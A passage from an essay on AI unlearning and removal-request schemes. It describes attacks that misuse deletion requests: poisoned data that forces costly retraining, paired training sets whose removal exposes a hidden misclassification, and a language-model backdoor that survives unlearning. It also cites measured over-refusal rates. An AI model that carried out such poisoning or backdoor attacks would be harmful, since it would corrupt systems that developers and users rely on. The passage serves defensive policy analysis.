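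The attacker also needs to know which names overlap. An attacker who can't see the target model's weights can look for overlaps in a related public model. This worked on Qwen, although the damage was usually smaller when the related model was less than half the target's size. A company that has never released a related model would be harder to attack this way.

### Requests that force expensive work

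In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) tried to waste the developer's computing power without changing the model's answers. They used a very simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s with one weight for each of 784 pixels. The unlearning method makes a quick correction after each request and tracks how much error these corrections could have introduced. When that error could be too large, the method retrains the model from scratch.

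The attacker contributes slightly altered pictures before training and later asks the developer to delete them one at a time. The deletion method handled about 8 of these requests before the developer had to retrain the model, compared with 132 requests for ordinary pictures.

Retraining takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a quick correction. If a quick correction takes one unit of time, an honest request takes an average of (132 + 1,000) / 133, or about 8.5 units. The attacker's requests take an average of about 110 units, or 13 times as long. The model was just as accurate as before, so an accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

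A flood of takedown notices has a similar effect on a small host, which has to read them all. But a bad notice takes about as long to read as a good one, so the sender needs a lot of them. The attacker in Marchant and colleagues' paper instead makes each request take more computation to process.

The developer can defend itself by making the model less sensitive to individual pictures. With stronger settings for this defense, the method handled 512 of the attacker's requests before retraining. But even without an attack, these settings lowered the model's accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%, which would affect every user.

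This attack probably wouldn't work directly on chatbots. Most unlearning methods for language models run for a number of training steps that the developer chooses, and Marchant and colleagues say that methods with a fixed running time are immune to the slowdown. They warn that the altered data might cause other problems for such methods, such as incomplete removal.

An ordinary flood of requests could still be expensive if the developer carried out each removal separately. Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and handle removals in a separate system that looks up information for it. As *SoK* points out, a new request then requires updating only that system, so a flood would do much less harm.

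### Requests that expose a hidden flaw

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the attacker adds two small sets of pictures to a model's training data. The first set alone would teach the model to make a particular mistake, but the second cancels that effect, so the trained model behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the developer to delete the second set, and when the developer complies, the model starts making the mistake.

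The researchers tested this on several kinds of image classifier. They changed no pixel by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the pictures still looked ordinary and their labels were still correct. Their example is a social network that uses a classifier to block unsafe images. An attacker could time a deletion request so that the classifier approves a damaging picture of a politician just before an election.

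This attack resembles publishing a backdated copy of an article and then citing it in a copyright notice. In both cases, the sender deceives the reviewer with something planted earlier. A reviewer can discover that the backdated copy is fake, but everything in the deletion request is true, since the attacker did supply those pictures and the developer did train on them. More thorough unlearning doesn't help either. Di and colleagues mostly had the developer retrain from scratch, the surest form of removal, and the retraining exposed the flaw.

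*UBA-Inf* and *ReVeil* (2025) describe similar attacks. In *ReVeil*, the company checks the trained model for planted flaws before releasing it, and the attacker can prepare the data without access to the model. The company could repeat its check after each removal, when the flaw is no longer hidden. Di and colleagues mention that other researchers have found defenses against the technique they used to plant the mistake, though an attacker could switch to another.

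*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a language model that seems to have forgotten something until a user enters a hidden trigger. The attacker in this study controls the unlearning process, so the study is a warning about dishonest developers and contractors. It doesn't show that an outsider's request could expose a flaw in a chatbot.

### Proof that the data was in training

Huang and colleagues thought the immediate risk was low in 2024 because few companies offered unlearning. A developer that answers complaints with an output filter avoids these attacks because it doesn't change the weights. Filters can be abused in other ways, as the hidden "David Mayer" picture showed. A developer that does change weights on request would need some checks.

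An obvious defense against harmful requests is to accept only data that the model was trained on. The developer could store a fingerprint of each training picture and reject anything that doesn't match. But Hu and colleagues point out that an honest person's copy may have changed slightly, for example if they converted it to another file format. If the developer required an exact match, it would reject that person's request too, and might then be breaking privacy law.

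Huang and colleagues tested six looser ways of matching, which worked fairly well against heavily altered pictures. But when the attacker kept the changes small, most of the methods rated the harmful pictures as closer to the originals than honest users' compressed copies were. With those methods, any threshold loose enough to accept the honest users' copies would also have accepted the harmful pictures. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) reports a similar failure, in which harmless-looking pictures got past every passive detector the researchers tried.

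A better solution is for the developer to use the requester's picture only to search the training data, then make the model unlearn the copy found there. Altered pictures never reach the model, and honest requesters lose nothing. However, the developer has to keep all its training data, which some privacy rules discourage.

An attacker could still choose which genuine pictures to withdraw. Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random sets of ten pictures. Withdrawing a typical set left the model wrong on 3.8% of the remaining training pictures, and the worst set left it wrong on 30.9%. To exploit this, an attacker would have to own ten pictures whose withdrawal is especially harmful and know which ones they were.

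None of this stops the attacks in *Hard to Forget* or *Hidden Poison*, where the data really was used in training, and none of it helps against a list of names.

For chatbots, requiring proof would also exclude some of the people with the best complaints. Brian Hood, for example, had no training document to point to. Even someone whose name appears in the training data may be unable to prove it, since developers rarely publish a full list of what they used.

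### Limits on requests

Limiting the number of requests works best against attacks that need many of them. At five requests a month, Marchant and colleagues' attacker would need more than eight years to submit 500 deletions from one account. Marchant and colleagues note that an attacker could create fake accounts, so the limit would also require an identity check. A limit would do little against Huang and colleagues' attack, which can fit into a single request with ten pictures.

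Most individuals have only one or two complaints and wouldn't notice such a limit, but a company with many works would. At five requests a month, Disney would need over three years to block the characters it agreed to license for Sora. The developer could allow more requests from senders with a good record, but that would again favor large companies over an illustrator sending a first batch of requests.

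### Tests before release

Testing the changed model before release would stop the crudest attacks. A company that found its classifier had become worse than guessing would not release it, and could go back to the previous version. Testing each category separately would also have caught the drop in accuracy on airplanes in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

A developer can't test everything a language model has learned. After applying unlearning to Llama, Li and colleagues asked the model to define each subject they considered at risk of damage. This test failed to flag 25–35% of those subjects, depending on the field. Asking two more questions about each subject reduced that to 5–18%. The researchers identified risk from overlaps inside the model, so some of the subjects that passed may have been undamaged. But the test can't detect damage to subjects the developer didn't think to include, and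 it would miss a flaw like the one in *Hidden Poison*, which affects a single picture the developer has never seen.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking for overlaps before unlearning. The developer compares the names in a request with a list of protected subjects, carries out the removal, and then repairs the model's knowledge of any protected subjects at risk. The repair restored most of the lost knowledge of the targets, but it also restored some of what the requester wanted removed. In the worst case, it brought back more than half of the lost knowledge about the subjects named in the request. If an honest person asked for an old bankruptcy to be forgotten, the developer might partly undo the removal to protect someone else's information.

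Someone also has to write the protected list. Nintendo would probably be on it, but a small competitor might not.

Testing also causes delays, especially if the developer handles requests in batches. Suppose one harmful request in a batch of 100 ruins the model. The developer could find it by repeatedly splitting the batch in half and testing one half, but this would take about seven rounds of unlearning and testing while the other 99 people waited. If the harm came from several requests acting together, splitting them up might hide the cause.

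## Two removal requests worked through

Most people who write to a developer won't be trying to damage its model, but even an honest request can deprive other people of useful answers. The two requests below are invented, as are all figures without a named source.

### A surgeon and her namesake

Two surgeons are named Jane Smith. One operates on hands in Ohio and has a clean record. The other operates on spines in Texas, where the medical board suspended her for six months in 2021. When people ask a popular chatbot about Dr. Jane Smith, its answers mention the suspension without specifying which surgeon was suspended. The Ohio surgeon is losing patients, so she asks the developer to keep claims that a board disciplined her out of the chatbot's answers.

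If the removal process copied section 512 without changes, Dr. Jane Smith would send the prompt, the answer and a statement that she believes in good faith that the answer is false. The developer would then have to decide whether such answers are worth keeping. Suppose that everything the chatbot says about the disciplinary record of anyone named Dr. Jane Smith is worth $10 to the developer.

Real cases show what people demand in damages, though they might win far less. Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that MacIsaac sought $1.5 million over an AI summary that he said falsely called him a sex offender. He dropped the suit in July. If liability would cost the developer $1.5 million, blocking the answers saves money when the chance of liability is above 1 in 150,000. The real chance may be low. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese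 survey of five disputes over false accusations by AI, lists no court award against an AI company as of mid-November. But even if the dispute would cost only $50,000 to settle, blocking is cheaper at any risk above 1 in 5,000.

So the developer blocks the information, and the simplest filter stops any answer that puts the surgeon's name near a word like "suspended". Patients in Texas who ask about their spine surgeon no longer learn about her suspension. The patients don't know about the block, and the surgeon has no reason to complain about it. Since nothing in section 512 makes a removal expire, the block could last for years.

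The filter may not even solve the Ohio surgeon's problem. According to Bot Mutiny, James Keene alleges in his amended complaint against Google that when someone asked about his net worth, Google answered that the name "refers to a criminal". A filter for the word "suspended" would miss a similar remark about Dr. Smith.

### The same request with safeguards

A better scheme would first require more evidence. The Ohio surgeon would prove her identity, attach the saved conversation and give her license number, which a reviewer can look up in the state's public records. This requirement resembles the European test for delisting inaccurate search results.

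OpenAI's policy of not investigating disputed facts is reasonable for a quarrel between two colleagues, but a reviewer who has already checked one medical register can easily search others for the same name. The scheme should require that search whenever a claim concerns something official registers record. Here, the search would find the Texas surgeon and show that the chatbot had confused two people.

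The developer should therefore help the chatbot tell the surgeons apart and keep information about the suspension available. It could start with the layer that is easiest to reverse, an instruction to ask which Dr. Smith the user means and to check the relevant register. The developer can't include thousands of such instructions in every conversation, so software would add this one only when the name comes up. If the chatbot still confused the surgeons, the developer could filter out answers that link the suspension to the Ohio surgeon's hospital or specialty. Any change to the weights could wait for the next scheduled training.

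The law would also have to limit the developer's liability for choosing the narrower fix. If it capped damages at $5,000 for a reasonable, documented decision, a 1 in 10,000 chance of liability would cost the developer 50 cents on average. The developer would then have a financial reason to keep answers worth $10.

Before switching on the change, the developer would test it on perhaps 50 nearby questions. Some would ask about the Texas surgeon, some about the Ohio surgeon's hospital, and some about people called Jane Smith who aren't doctors. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken input on harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones, and Gemini-2.5 wrongly refused an average of 66.2% of them. Refusals fell in every model when the researchers added a written description of the background. The benchmark concerns general safety training, so its percentages don't apply to a block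 on one claim. But the developer should still try each question with and without context, such as the surgeon's state.

### Who objects when nobody uploaded anything

Users can object only if they know something is missing. When the chatbot withholds information because of a request, it could say so and link to an objection form. The wording would have to be the same for every kind of limit, or users might assume the Ohio surgeon had something to hide.

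Most users won't object, so the scheme also needs someone whose job is to object for them. Large AI companies could fund an independent public advocate, who would see requests about professional misconduct or shared names before a block became permanent. The advocate would argue for the Texas patients, much as an uploader argues for restoring a removed file. Nobody seems to have tried this with a chatbot, so its cost and usefulness are unknown.

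Audits of refusals have more evidence behind them. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a public system called AI Watchman that prompts models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records what they refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. The system detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of text related to Israel rose sharply, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion.

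AI Watchman shows that outsiders can detect a block on a topic, but blocks on individual people are much harder to find. If a chatbot had data on 100 million people and blocked 10,000 of them, an auditor who asked about 10,000 of the 100 million at random would expect to find one block. Auditors would therefore need to draw their sample from the developer's list of blocks.

### Expiry, publication and penalties

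The change should expire after a year unless the Ohio surgeon renews it, which should take her only a minute. By then the developer may have a new model that doesn't confuse the two surgeons. If the new model still confuses them, the renewal gives the developer a reason to repeat the tests.

A public log could record this as a request about professional discipline involving a shared name, with the outcome, the layer changed, the test results and the expiry date, while omitting the name and the accusation. The closest proposal is GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, which asks developers to report regularly on how well their models follow the companies' published rules and to compile significant violations. It covers models that break those rules rather than blocks that people have requested.

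Section 512(f) relies on the injured uploader to sue over a false notice. Here the advocate could sue instead, and any penalty would help pay for audits. To discourage careless requests, the developer could accept three for free and then ask for a $50 deposit on each additional one, which it would return unless the request was baseless. Someone with one or two real complaints would pay nothing, while a sender like Ella Miller, who made nearly a million requests in six months, would have to deposit almost $50 million.

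A small company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model would have to accept the surgeon's request, forward it to the model's developer and tell her the result. It wouldn't have to pay for the advocate or audits. This exemption should depend on how many users the company has, as well as how many staff. A site that hosts downloadable models could forward the complaint to whoever uploaded the model, as Canadian internet providers do with copyright notices. It shouldn't have to remove a general-purpose model because of one false claim.

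### When the accusation is true

Suppose the Texas surgeon asks the developer to stop mentioning her suspension. Under an unmodified copy of section 512, the developer would probably grant this request too, because it has the same reasons to comply.

A Dutch court considered a similar request from a surgeon. A disciplinary panel had struck her off the medical register over her care of a patient after an operation, but on appeal she received a conditional suspension instead. According to DutchNews.nl's *Doctor given formal reprimand wins right to be ‘forgotten’ by Google* (2019), a search for her name still led first to a website with a blacklist of doctors. Google and the privacy regulator refused to remove the links, but the court ruled in her favor.

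An appeal court reversed that decision. According to Dommering's *Annotatie NJ 2022/259* (2022), the court reasoned that the information was recent, largely factual and relevant to her patients, and concerned only her professional conduct. The court also noted Google's undisputed statement that hardly anyone consults the official register. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the ruling, according to ComplyCloud.

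The case also suggests when such information might stop mattering. The register showed the measure during the surgeon's two-year probation, which ended in 2018, and for five years afterward. To avoid deciding for itself how long patients need to know, a developer could refuse the Texas surgeon's request for as long as her own state's register lists the suspension, and reconsider it after that.

### Ten thousand requests

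Suppose the developer gets 10,000 requests and 30% are invalid. That is close to the share of copyright requests that Urban and colleagues found questionable, though a questionable request isn't necessarily invalid. Suppose also that one in ten valid requests involves a shared name, like the Ohio surgeon's.

Under the bare copy, software grants every request, at 10 cents each. With safeguards, the form screens out 1,000 invalid requests and 500 valid ones whose senders can't supply the evidence. Reviewing each of the other 8,500 takes 20 minutes and costs $10. Reviewers catch four out of five invalid requests but also refuse 4% of the valid ones.

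Testing nearby questions costs 50 cents per granted request and catches four out of five blocks that affect a namesake. Narrowing each block caught costs another $10. Finally, auditors recheck 5% of the granted requests at $50 each and correct the mistakes they find.

| | Bare copy of section 512 | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid requests granted | 3,000 | 380 |
| Valid requests granted with a block that hides facts about a namesake | 700 | About 120 |
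| Valid requests turned away | 0 | 760 |
| Cost of handling all requests | $1,000 | About $110,000 |

The safeguards prevent about 3,200 mistaken or overbroad blocks, at roughly $34 each. But they leave about one in nine people with valid requests without help, including people who are telling the truth and can't prove it. Those people need an appeal, which would add to the cost.

A developer would need a reason to spend $85,000 on reviewers, such as a $1,000 charge for each invalid request that auditors find it has granted. If it approved everything, auditors would check 500 requests, find about 150 invalid ones and charge it $150,000. With reviewers, it would owe about $20,000 for 20 mistakes, bringing its total cost to $105,000.

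This result depends heavily on the share of invalid requests. If only 5% were invalid, a developer that approved everything would owe about $25,000, much less than the reviews would cost. The form and reviewers would also turn away about 1,030 valid requests while preventing only about 430 wrong removals. The developer should therefore check a random sample first and reserve full review for the kinds of request that are often invalid.

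### A report of dangerous help

In the second invented request, a chemist finds that a chatbot will help someone fix a failed attempt to make a toxic gas if they describe the problem in a certain way. She reports it to the developer and tells nobody else.

A literal copy of section 512 would reject the chemist's notice, because she doesn't own anything that the chatbot has copied. Suppose lawmakers let anyone complain. The developer might face $100 million in damages after an attack, but the chance that an attack happens and a court holds the developer liable may be only 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected cost $10,000. The developer won't refuse all questions about making chemicals if that would lose it $2 million in subscriptions. It will block only the chemist's exact prompt, which costs almost nothing, although a reworded prompt may still work.

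The developer blocked too much in response to the surgeon's request, but here it does too little. It considers harm to the public only to the extent that a court might make it pay. The scheme therefore needs a duty to investigate that a regulator can enforce.

To act quickly, the developer should add a temporary filter within a day, before it has finished checking the report. This will block many harmless questions. If the chatbot gets 500,000 chemistry questions a day and the filter refuses 2% of them, 10,000 questions a day go unanswered. A narrower filter that refused 0.1% would block 500. The temporary filter should expire after two weeks unless the developer has confirmed the problem and narrowed the block.

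The chemist shouldn't have to prove an injury or a right of ownership. She should name the version of the chatbot she used and give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the answer. It is harder to judge how much the answer would help an attacker. Bogen and colleagues point out that this depends on what the user already knows, since details of a single harmless-looking reaction could complete a recipe for someone who has the rest. The reviewer should therefore also be a chemist, and a review might cost $1,500 for a day's work instead of $10 for 20 minutes. The developer can afford that if it gets few such reports.

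Changing the weights is no more attractive here than in the surgeon's case. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, so removing all the relevant knowledge would take away far too much. They recommend that regulators expect reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. For this report, reasonable efforts would include testing reworded prompts and filtering both questions and answers.

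Testing nearby questions fits this case well, because a filter on toxic gases could easily refuse a student's question about cleaning products. Outside audits would also work better than they do for named people, since auditors know which subject to check. They could adapt AI Watchman's method to an ordinary chemistry syllabus and compare refusals before and after the change. The public advocate would need clearance to read the report. Users should still be able to object to a refusal, but the chatbot shouldn't tell them which words triggered it, because an attacker could use that to get around the filter.

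The developer can't publish the prompt, and even a detailed description might help someone rediscover it. On the day the report arrives, the log could give only the date, the general subject and whether a temporary filter is on. It could also include a cryptographic hash of the report, so that a regulator could later confirm that nobody had altered the report. Other developers should get the details privately.

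Deposits would be a mistake here because they would discourage researchers from reporting real dangers. Someone who repeatedly sends reports that nobody can reproduce could go to the back of the queue, but only fabricated evidence should lead to a penalty.

Small developers could again skip the audits, but not the temporary filter, because dangerous instructions are just as harmful when they come from a small company. If a small developer rents its model from a larger company, the larger company can add the filter. If it runs an open-weight model itself and has nobody available at the weekend, it may have to take the chatbot offline until Monday.

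A site that hosts the model could pause downloads while experts check the report. This is easier to justify than removing the model over a false claim about a surgeon. A pause wouldn't affect existing copies, so the developer also needs to look for this kind of problem before releasing the weights.
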